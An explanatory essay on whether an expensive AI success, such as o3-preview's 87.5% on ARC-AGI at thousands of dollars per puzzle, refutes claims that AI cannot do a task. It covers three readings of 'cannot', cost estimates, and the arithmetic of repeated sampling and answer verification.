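# Does an AI success that costs a fortune refute the claim that AI cannot do the task?

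## What does "cannot" mean when no budget is stated?

People who claim that AI cannot do some task seldom say how much an attempt may cost. Yet many current models do better, sometimes much better, when users pay for more computation while the model works. A system can therefore succeed at a task people said it could not do, but at a price no one would normally pay. In December 2024, o3-preview, an early version of an OpenAI model, solved 87.5% of a set of puzzles at an estimated cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test. Whether such a success refutes the claim depends on what the claimant meant by "cannot", which has at least three readings.

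### Tokens, prices and a puzzle

Developers train a language model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers using large amounts of text. They or their customers then run the trained model on tasks, and the computation this takes is called inference compute, or test-time compute. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Computation grows with the number of tokens, so a token count is a rough measure of inference compute. Providers charge by the token, usually quoting a price per million, and multiplying the token count by the price per token gives the cost.

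The puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a family of tests that dates back to 2019. A puzzle in the first two generations shows two or three pairs of small grids made of coloured squares. The same unstated rule turns the left-hand grid into the right-hand one in every pair. For example, the rule might be to fill closed blue outlines with yellow and leave open ones empty. The solver then gets a new left-hand grid and has to produce the matching right-hand grid, with every square correct. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the solver has to work it out from those few examples. People mostly find this easy.

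Suppose that a model uses 40,000 tokens to attempt one such puzzle and that a million tokens cost $10. (All figures here are invented.) One attempt costs 40,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.40. A run over 100 puzzles costs $40. If the model solves 50 of them, the cost per task is $0.40 and the cost per success, which is the total cost divided by the number of solved puzzles, is $0.80. If the model instead attempts every puzzle 50 times and chooses among its answers, the cost per task rises to $20 and the total to $2,000. If it then solves 80 puzzles, the cost per success is $25. The additional successes cost more than that average, because the extra $1,960 yielded only 30 more solved puzzles, at about $65 each, and an argument about what AI cannot do would be about those 30.

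### How spending buys success

The simplest way to spend more is to let the model reason for longer. Before answering, it writes out intermediate work, in which it tries a rule, checks it against the examples, drops it and tries another. Every token of this work adds to the bill, so longer reasoning costs more. It does not always help, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call because accuracy had peaked there in earlier results on one of its tests.

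Another way is repeated sampling. A model chooses each token partly by chance, so it can produce different answers when it attempts the same puzzle many times. If it succeeds once in twenty attempts, a hundred attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer, but a person or program still has to find it. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes a selection mechanism that picks the final answer from a set of candidates. This mechanism may be a vote, a second model that scores the candidates, or, for software, a test that a correct program passes. A vote does badly when only one answer in twenty is right and some wrong answer is more common. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) identifies the method's two bottlenecks as selecting the right answer and the time it takes to generate so many full solutions.

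Money can also be spent on agents, which are models that act through software tools. An agent runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. The money buys more steps and retries after a failure. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes this as exploring other actions and outcomes as well as reasoning for longer. For its web-searching agents, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) sets the budget for a single run as a maximum number of tool calls, after which the search tool returns nothing more. In practice the methods are combined, because the same agent can also make many separate runs and put the results to a vote.

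How much extra spending helps depends heavily on the task, and also on whether the model gets feedback. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models budgets far above the usual ones, let them resubmit answers up to 999 times, and recorded how scores rose with the tokens used. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely and the sample held only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 of a point. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25 points when the experimenters told the model after each try whether it was right, and 9 points when they did not. Someone working on an unsolved problem usually has no one to confirm a correct answer, so the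 25-point gain overstates what money alone would buy them.

Where more spending helps, the returns tend to diminish. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each equal gain took about twice as many tokens as the one before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every period of model releases it covers. These findings need not conflict, since McFadyen and colleagues saw both patterns. All ten models they tested on short hacking exercises were still improving at a limit of 50 million tokens, while all six they tested on HealthBench had stopped improving before 16,000.

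### Three readings of "AI cannot do X"

Harding and Sharadin observed in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that researchers measure what models can do without having examined what it means to say that a model can do something. Researchers also haven't examined what it means to say that a model cannot do something.

On the strongest reading, "cannot" means that no system of this kind could do the task at any cost. Suppose a psychologist says that no language model will ever work out the rule of a puzzle unlike anything in its training data, however long it runs. A success at a million dollars a puzzle would refute that claim as thoroughly as a success at one cent, provided that the puzzle really was new, the system was a language model in the psychologist's sense, and the model did not succeed by luck. Luck is hard to rule out. *Agentic Large Language Models*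 (2026) repeats a warning from cognitive science that neither passing nor failing a single test proves whether a system has a capacity. To deal with this, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five separate attempts.

Repeated failures cannot establish that AI is unable to do a task at any cost, because each failure may only mean that the budget ran out. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A claim that AI cannot do a task at any cost therefore also needs an argument about how such systems work. ARC Prize offered one when it wrote that extra compute could not have brought GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to o3-preview's scores.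 In its view, older models could retrieve and apply learned patterns but could not recombine them into a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

The claim that computers in general cannot do a task "at any cost" is false for trivial reasons. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asked what it could mean to say that humans can perform a task and computers cannot. His example was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Any such conversation is finite, so in principle a table could list every possible conversation up to a given point, with a suitable reply to each. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but a computer that looked up its replies there would pass the test. Aaronson concluded that anyone who calls passing it flatly impossible has to talk about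 resources. The same is true of grid puzzles. A ten-by-ten grid in ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible fillings, and a program that printed all of them would print the right one. The at-any-cost claim has content only when the claimant names a kind of system and limits the number of answers it may submit.

People probably more often mean that AI cannot do X within some ordinary budget. An engineer might say that no coding agent can move her company's billing program to a new programming language on 5 million tokens. A success at 4 million tokens would refute her claim, but a success at 500 million would not. Her claim is easy to test because it states a budget, but most speakers leave the budget out and trust the listener to know what is usual.

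No token budget is standard across evaluations. McFadyen and colleagues found that published evaluations typically use about 16,000 tokens for HealthBench and as many as 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. The common budget for FrontierMath had grown from 100,000 tokens to 1 million. The starting budget can also change how much extra tokens appear to help. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on two software tests, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues started from the upper end of the published range, 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro and 7.3 million for TerminalBench, and found that going beyond it added 0.3 and 1.3 points respectively. If one engineer considers 1 million tokens ordinary and another considers 10 million ordinary, they could watch the same agent succeed and disagree about whether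 it had done what people said it could not.

On the remaining, commercial reading, "AI cannot do X" means that AI cannot do X at a price anyone would pay. Say a publisher claims that no AI system can translate a novel to a printable standard for less than the $10,000 he pays a translator. A benchmark score reported without costs does not test that claim. To refute him, someone would have to show that the cost per success, including failed attempts and the editor's corrections, is below $10,000. It would be even better evidence if publishers had bought such translations. The answer depends on the buyer, since a sum that is absurd for solving a coloured-grid puzzle may be trivial to someone who wants a way into a bank's network. McFadyen and colleagues make the related point about misuse that results at high budgets bear on what well-resourced actors could achieve, and results at low budgets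 bear on what everybody else could.

A commercial claim also applies to a particular date, even if the speaker doesn't state it. If a provider halves its price, the same model may become able to do a job for $50 when it couldn't before, but the price cut doesn't change whether the model can do the job on 5 million tokens.

One very expensive success, if it is genuine, therefore refutes the at-any-cost claim and leaves the other two unaffected. Disputes start when the speaker said only "cannot". His audience may have understood him to mean that no such system could ever do the task. After the success he can reply, perhaps truthfully, that he meant it could not be done at a sensible price.

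### The same ambiguity in law and mathematics

Contract law sometimes treats a job as impossible because it would cost too much. In 1911 the builders of a concrete bridge in South Pasadena, California, agreed to take all the gravel and earth they needed from one company's land. They took 50,131 cubic yards and stopped, because the rest lay below the water level and would have cost ten or twelve times the usual amount per yard to extract. The landowner sued over the shortfall. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard*, Sloss (1916) did not dispute that a steam dredger could have lifted more gravel, but he excused the builders. He held that the law treats what is impracticable as impossible, and that a job is impracticable if it can only be done at "an excessive and unreasonable cost". The same court cited his opinion in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944) for a modern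 definition of impossibility that includes extreme impracticability. Sloss added that a job is not excused merely because it costs more than expected or loses money. American sales law has a similar limit: the New York Uniform Commercial Code's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* requires an event whose absence was "a basic assumption on which the contract was made", and the official comment in the D.C. Code explains that increased cost alone is not enough. The comparison with AI fails at this point, because the court was deciding which party should bear a loss, and it looked to what both had assumed when they signed. A claim about AI has no contract behind it to settle how much is too much, and excusing someone from paying for a job does not establish whether the job can be done.

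Mathematicians draw the distinction more sharply. A problem is computable if some procedure solves it in a finite number of steps, however large, and feasible if the number of steps stays manageable as the problem grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of factoring. Trying divisors one after another will eventually factor any number, yet there are numbers of about 400 digits that nobody is likely to factor with any existing combination of machines and methods. In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed counting a problem as feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, which rules out growth like 2ⁿ. This gives "cannot in practice" an exact meaning that does not depend on anybody's budget, but it suits disputes about AI badly. It describes how the number of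 steps grows as problems get larger without limit, whereas a test like ARC-AGI consists of a fixed number of small problems. The problems it classes as infeasible are also of little use in these disputes, since, as Aaronson stresses, experience suggests that they are at least as hard for people as for computers. The most serious difficulty is that the definition ignores constant factors, so a method that needed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *n* steps would still count as feasible. It therefore cannot separate a system that does a job for $5 from one that does the same job for $5,000, although the disagreement about an expensive success is entirely about that difference in price.

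## What happened when o3 was given 172 times more compute on ARC-AGI?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 as a test that a system could not pass by memorising. Language models did very badly on it for five years. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reprints a list of OpenAI models' scores by Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet: 0% for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, 2% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Later in 2024, o3-preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

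### What Chollet and ARC Prize had said

On 11 June 2024 Chollet and Knoop announced more than $1 million in prizes for solving ARC-AGI. In the launch post, ARC Prize (2024) claimed that large language models (LLMs) memorise patterns of reasoning and reapply them, but "cannot generate new reasoning based on novel situations". It also said that scaling up LLMs would not enable them to learn new skills, and that the test was "impossible for modern AI". The best score by any system at the time was 34%.

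The post didn't specify a budget, and its wording fits the at-any-cost reading. But it dismissed only scaling in training, meaning bigger models and more data. It also called for new architectures or algorithms that would let a system learn while working on a puzzle. So people could take a model that succeeded by doing far more computation on each puzzle as either a counterexample to the post or the new idea it called for.

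Chollet was more careful in an interview that came out the same day, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what it would mean if the biggest model reached 80% within a year. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would do so, but that it was possible and he would then want to know how. If the developers had trained it on millions of similar puzzles, he said, it would still be relying on memory. He would change his mind about LLMs if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to a task that was truly new to it.

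Chollet thought the LLMs of the time couldn't do this because their weights don't change while people use them. The best LLM-based entry, by Jack Cole, had reached about 35% by retraining a small model on each test puzzle as it came up. Without that step, Chollet said, such a system got 1% or 2%. He expected a better solution to combine what LLMs know with a much deeper search through possible methods.

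By autumn, "impossible" already looked doubtful. OpenAI had released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and Knoop's list gives 21% for the preview of o1, 32% for o1 at its high setting and about 50% for o1-pro, a more expensive version. In December, ARC Prize said that when progress was stalled in June, every notable system was an LLM built exclusively on deep learning. This narrowed the target from "modern AI" shortly before the o3 result made that necessary.

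### The run

ARC Prize and OpenAI presented the results together on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize had tested o3-preview on 400 published puzzles and on 100 from its semi-private set, which it doesn't publish but sends to companies' models over the internet. Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) explains that the semi-private set exists because the organisers did not want their fully private puzzles to reach companies that might train on them.

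At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 in two settings, one with 6 attempts, or samples, at each puzzle and the other with 1,024.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given |

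(The scores on 100 puzzles include fractions because, as Mitchell notes, some puzzles have more than one test grid.)

On the semi-private puzzles, o3 used the extra compute almost entirely to make more attempts. The number of attempts rose by a factor of 171 and the number of tokens by a factor of 170, so the model wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both the low- and high-compute settings. Ord (2025) estimated that this was about 137 pages per attempt and, in the high-compute setting, 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The time per puzzle grew only about elevenfold, presumably because OpenAI ran many attempts in parallel.

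The extra compute raised o3's score by 11.8 percentage points. A factor of 172 is about seven and a half doublings, so each doubling added around 1.6 points on average. With results from only two compute settings, we can't tell whether the gain was spread evenly across the doublings or came mostly from the first few.

The token count for the public puzzles rises by a factor of only 86 between the two settings, so either the attempts in the larger run were half as long or one of the counts is wrong. The public puzzles are weaker evidence than the private ones in any case. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported signs that the public set was easier, and Chollet had told Patel that models train on the website that hosts the public puzzles.

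OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, which Mitchell gives as 300 of 400 puzzles. These are separate from the 500 puzzles in the test. Three hundred is far fewer than the millions Chollet had worried about in June, when he also accepted that a model would need some training on the basic concepts behind the puzzles. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, and Ord noted that OpenAI had released no results showing how much of the gain came from it. In April 2025 ARC Prize described the training more loosely as covering 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which taken literally would include puzzles from the test itself. The December wording is more specific, and Mitchell's count agrees with it.

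### One run, three prices

OpenAI wasn't selling o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated the cost of the run by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model. ARC Prize has since twice changed the price it uses, so the same run has had three different cost estimates.

On launch day, ARC Prize reported that the run on the 400 public puzzles at 6 samples cost $6,677. That run used 111 million tokens, which works out to $60 per million, the price Interconnects gives for text written by OpenAI's o1. At that price, the 33.5 million tokens of the semi-private run cost $2,010, or about $20 per puzzle. ARC Prize withheld the cost of the 1,024-sample runs because OpenAI had not settled its prices, but 5.7 billion tokens would cost $342,000 at the same rate, or $3,420 per puzzle. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* also gives a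 figure of about $3,400.

In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher. According to Dataconomy, Knoop considered o1-pro the closer comparison because of the amount of computation o3-preview had used at test time. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro, a more expensive version of the o3 it had released by then. Multiplying out the token counts gives these costs for the semi-private puzzles:

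| Date of estimate | Borrowed price | Per million tokens | Per puzzle, 6 samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The bottom row matches ARC Prize's current table, except that the table lists $26 where the division gives $26.80. Ord and the press rounded the March figure for the larger run to $30,000. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second generation of puzzles, gives $20,000, which is too low for a run that used 172 times the computation of one that cost $200 per puzzle.

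Suppose someone had claimed in 2024 that no AI system could solve three quarters of these puzzles for less than $100 each. ARC Prize's December 2024 cost estimate for o3-preview refuted that claim. Its March 2025 estimate for the same run was too high to refute it, but its December 2025 estimate was low enough to refute it again.

It is hard to say which price is best. The March price may count the sampling twice. Interconnects cites an account on which o1-pro answers each question several times and returns the most common answer. If o1-pro's higher price covers those hidden attempts, ARC Prize should not have applied it to a token count that already included all of o3-preview's attempts. But the o3-pro price may be too low. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that OpenAI described the released o3 as a smaller model than the preview, and larger models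 usually cost more per token to run. None of the three estimates shows what OpenAI itself spent.

ARC Prize also seems not to have updated one row of its table when it last changed the prices. The 6-sample run on the public puzzles is still listed at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, which is about $600 per million tokens, the March price. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per puzzle. The table therefore shows the public puzzles as six times as expensive as the semi-private ones, although the model used fewer tokens per public puzzle.

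The repricing also changes whether o3 met ARC Prize's spending limit. ARC Prize put the 75.7% score in first place on its public leaderboard because the run had cost less than $10,000, the most an entrant could spend on all 500 puzzles. At launch prices, the two 6-sample runs cost about $8,700 in total, within the limit. At March prices, the 100 semi-private puzzles alone cost about $20,000, twice the limit. At December 2025 prices, the two runs cost $11,560, slightly over the limit.

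In March, ARC Prize removed only the 1,024-sample result from its chart. According to a note quoted by Sherwood News, the chart showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. By that rule, ARC Prize should have removed the 75.7% result too. Ord described the limit as $10,000 per task, which fits what ARC Prize did, since the result it kept now stood at $200 per task and the one it removed at more than $30,000.

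The same problem arose in a prediction market. The question, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, had a cost limit of roughly $10,000, and its author had warned that it was unclear how to treat private models with no known price. It resolved "no" for 1 January 2025. Less than two weeks earlier, o3-preview had scored 82.8% on that set within the limit and 91.5% at a cost far above it.

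Whatever the right price, o3-preview needed very large sums only for the last dozen or so puzzles it solved. At the December 2025 prices, the 6-sample run cost $35 per solved puzzle and the 1,024-sample run about $5,200. The second run solved about 12 more puzzles, at around $38,000 for each additional one. People who discuss o3-preview as a success that cost a fortune are talking about this step, from 75.7% to 87.5%. The step from GPT-4o's 5% to 75.7% cost $20 to $200 per puzzle, which is a lot for one puzzle but not a fortune.

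### What Chollet and others made of it

In ARC Prize's analysis, which he wrote, Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which is close to what he had told Patel would change his mind. He denied that the scores came merely from brute force. Whether they did depends on how the model used its samples. He also thought o3 was not yet economical, since one could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle.

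He did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as broadly capable as a human. It still failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9% of the public ones even at 1,024 samples. He expected o3 to score below 30% on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and a smart person to score over 95%. In June he had already told Patel that a good solution to ARC-AGI would be a huge milestone but not necessarily AGI.

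He didn't think the result refuted what he and ARC Prize had said about LLMs, because he thought o3 was a different kind of system. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of written reasoning, with a second model judging which were promising. That would be the deep search he had called for in June. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejected this guess in Interconnects. He saw no evidence of a special search and thought o3 was a language model that OpenAI had trained further by rewarding good answers, with a vote among its samples to choose the final answer. Mitchell also thought the samples were independent attempts followed by a vote, but would not say which man was right about the reasoning inside each attempt.

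If Lambert is right, an LLM produced new reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, and ARC Prize's claim that LLMs cannot do so was false. ARC Prize could reply that the extra training was one of the new algorithms it had asked for. This disagreement is about what kind of system o3 is, not what the run cost, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to settle it.

Chollet doubted that AI would reach 80% on ARC-AGI within a year, but it is hard to judge whether he was right because he did not say which puzzles he meant or how much computation he would allow. Six months later, o3-preview scored below 80% on the semi-private puzzles with 6 samples and above 80% with 1,024. On the public puzzles, it scored above 80% in both settings.

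Whether o3 matched people also depends on which people it is compared with. Chollet had told Patel that average people scored about 85%, slightly below o3's 87.5%. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the two people who first checked the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Mitchell called the performance amazing, but she objected that it went against one of the assumptions that had attracted her to the test: that an intelligent system should need little computation to solve a new task. She also wanted to know whether o3 had grasped the concepts behind the puzzles, which a high score on 100 puzzles can't show, however little it costs. To find out, she proposed testing o3 on variations of the same puzzles and on the same concepts in other settings.

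Ord was harsher, calling the 1,024-sample run "preposterous" and remarking that his ten-year-old could solve such puzzles in about four minutes. He also argued that although o3 had seemed to do better on the original chart than o1 would have for the same money, the March prices put it barely above the trend of the o1 models. He thought the training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the rest. The price comparison depends on a tenfold increase that ARC Prize has since mostly reversed, but his point about the training still stands.

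Chollet himself gave a reason not to make too much of o3's score. A large combination of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's own competition could by then reach 81% on the private puzzles, and he concluded that the first generation of the test was nearing the end of its usefulness. Still, a year later, ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems such as o3 alongside the invention of LLMs in importance, while maintaining that AGI would need new ideas.

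### The o3 that people could buy

OpenAI released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025, and it was not the model that ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, on the same 100 semi-private puzzles. (At medium the model returned answers to only 93 of them, and ARC Prize marked the others wrong.)

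At the high setting, the model failed to answer or ran out of time on most puzzles. It returned 37 answers, and 82% were correct. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier. Quoting the 82% beside December's 87.5% would compare about 30 solved puzzles with 87.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 differed from the preview in that it could handle images, had been adjusted for chat and other products, and used less test-time computation. OpenAI also said it had not trained the new model directly on ARC-AGI, although the public puzzles were probably in its training data. Because several things changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 75.7% to 53% came from less computation and how much from less practice on the puzzles.

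The December result stands despite the lower scores, since ARC Prize ran that test itself. But the lower scores matter a great deal to the commercial reading of "cannot", because in April 2025 a customer could not buy the system that had scored 87.5%, at $4,560 a puzzle or any other price. ARC Prize did publish the preview's attempts at the public puzzles, so outsiders could inspect its answers but not repeat the run.

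In one respect, the released model is the better evidence against the claims of June 2024, because it scored 53% without direct training on the puzzles or a thousand attempts at each. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and according to ARC Prize, typical systems that wrote out a single chain of reasoning had levelled off at around 30%. On ARC-AGI-2, the released model scored below 3%, far under the 30% that Chollet had given as a possible ceiling for o3.

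### The FrontierMath score

OpenAI's December announcement included a second surprising result, a score of 25% for o3 on the FrontierMath problems, where no earlier model had scored above about 2%. A few weeks before, the mathematician Terence Tao had said of the problems he saw, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." The 25% did not show that he was wrong, because he was commenting on the hardest part of the set, as Interconnects notes. *o3*, a forum post about the announcement, adds that about a quarter of the problems were at the level of mathematical olympiads or undergraduate courses, so a model could in principle have reached 25% without solving any of the hardest ones.

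The o3 bar in OpenAI's chart also had a dark part that reached about 7% and a lighter part that reached 25%. OpenAI did not explain the difference. The forum post interprets the dark part as the score with one attempt per problem. That would match OpenAI's earlier charts for o1, where, according to Interconnects, the solid bar showed the score with one attempt and the shaded part showed the score with a vote among 64. If OpenAI used the same convention for o3, more than two thirds of the headline score came from repeated sampling.

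Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains FrontierMath, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%. That is much closer to the dark part of the bar than to the announced 25%, as one would expect if heavy sampling had produced most of that 25%. The comparison is only suggestive, because Epoch tested a different model on a newer version of the problem set.

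## Is success by heavy sampling just brute force?

OpenAI got the last dozen or so of o3-preview's successes by having the model attempt each puzzle 1,024 times instead of 6. A burglar who tries every combination will eventually open a safe without knowing how it works, and heavy sampling can look much the same. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how likely each attempt was to succeed and how OpenAI picked out the right answers.

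### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Call the chance that one attempt is correct *p*. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt. With six attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 0.6%. With 1,024 attempts, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. But if the chance per attempt is one in a million, 1,024 attempts give only a 0.1% chance of success.

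Coverage, or pass@k, is the average of this quantity over all the problems in a test. It can't be calculated from a model's average success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at half the problems and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, and putting 10% into the formula gives 99.5% coverage at 50 attempts. True coverage is 50%, because more attempts don't help with problems the model never solves. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using the average success rate in the formula never underestimates coverage.

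In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers draw *n* attempts at a problem, count the correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that include at least one correct attempt. If one of ten attempts is correct, half of all groups of five include it. This only works when *k* is no larger than *n*. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that the data leave coverage for larger *k* partly undetermined, however many problems the test has. For example, 256 failures in a row might mean that *p* is zero or that it is 1 in 2,000. If *p* is 1 in 2,000, there is an 88% chance that 256 attempts all fail, but 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Concluding from the 256 failures that the model could not solve the problem at any cost therefore assumes that *p* is zero.

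### Large Language Monkeys

The best-known measurements come from mid-2024, before OpenAI released o1. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: two of mathematical word problems, one of formal proofs and one of competitive programming. On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs, they stopped at 250 attempts per problem to save money.

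Coverage rose on all five tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. But the eight Pythia models, which the researchers suspected had seen less code in training, solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts.

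Heavy sampling was sometimes the cheap option. In one comparison, Brown and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model five attempts at each of the 300 bugs and two stronger models one attempt each, at the prices of the time. Dividing their total costs by the number of bugs fixed gives the cost per success:

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
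| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

These figures assume that someone can tell which of the five attempts worked. Brown and colleagues used the same software tests that graded the answers. A programmer with a new bug would usually have to write such tests first. The tests weren't fully reliable either: for 11.3% of the bugs, they could pass a program on one run and fail the same program on the next. (Leaving those bugs out gave similar results.)

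### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Word problems have no such tests, so Brown and colleagues tried three common ways of choosing an answer: taking the one that appeared most often, taking the one that a second model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly at least once from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the share for which the best of the three methods chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

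Taking more samples doesn't fix a vote when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with the rest of its answers scattered. The right answer will sometimes win by luck in a small sample, but almost never in a sample of thousands, so more attempts make the vote worse on this problem. If no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, the right answer would win a large vote with the same 20%.

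Bay and Yearick measured this on 500 problems from MATH, using records of 256 attempts at each by a very small Llama model. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 attempts and hardly improved it after that, while coverage reached 88%. The model was right in more than half its attempts on only 20% of the problems, so in over half of the vote's successes, the right answer was the most common one but not a majority.

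If Lambert and Mitchell are right that o3-preview's final answers came from a vote, the example with a 0.1% chance per attempt doesn't describe what it did. A correct grid that appeared once in 1,024 attempts would have lost to wrong grids that appeared more often. To win, it had to be among the model's most common answers. The extra attempts would mainly have made the count more reliable. If o3-preview's vote also settled by about 64 attempts, OpenAI could have got most of the gain for around $285 a puzzle instead of $4,560, at the December 2025 price. That is a guess, since Bay and Yearick's model was far weaker and its answers were numbers and formulas, not grids.

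### Checks that make mistakes

People who can check answers don't need a vote. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a mathematician who has written a claim in the checker's language can let a model try until something passes. Most checks are less reliable. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability *p*, and wrong but accepted with probability *f*. If the model keeps trying until the check accepts an answer, that answer is correct with probability *p*/(*p* + *f*), no matter how many attempts it took or how much they cost. If *p* and *f* are both 0.1%, half the accepted answers are wrong. If *f* rises to 1%, ten out of eleven are wrong.

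Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much this matters in programming. They used two sets of short exercises. Each exercise came with a few tests, and other researchers had later written far more thorough ones. They drew at least 200 attempts per exercise from each model on one set and 50 on the other, kept the programs that passed the original tests, and ran them on the thorough tests. One of these programs was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

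The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the more often its accepted programs turned out to be wrong. For several models, accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have brought them up to GPT-4o's accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues also worked out how many attempts are worth making if a correct program earns one point and accepting a faulty one loses four. Even with free computation, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they compared. The models solved the easy exercises within a few attempts, and programs accepted on the remaining hard ones were more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for mistakes was smaller, the best number was much higher for some models, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

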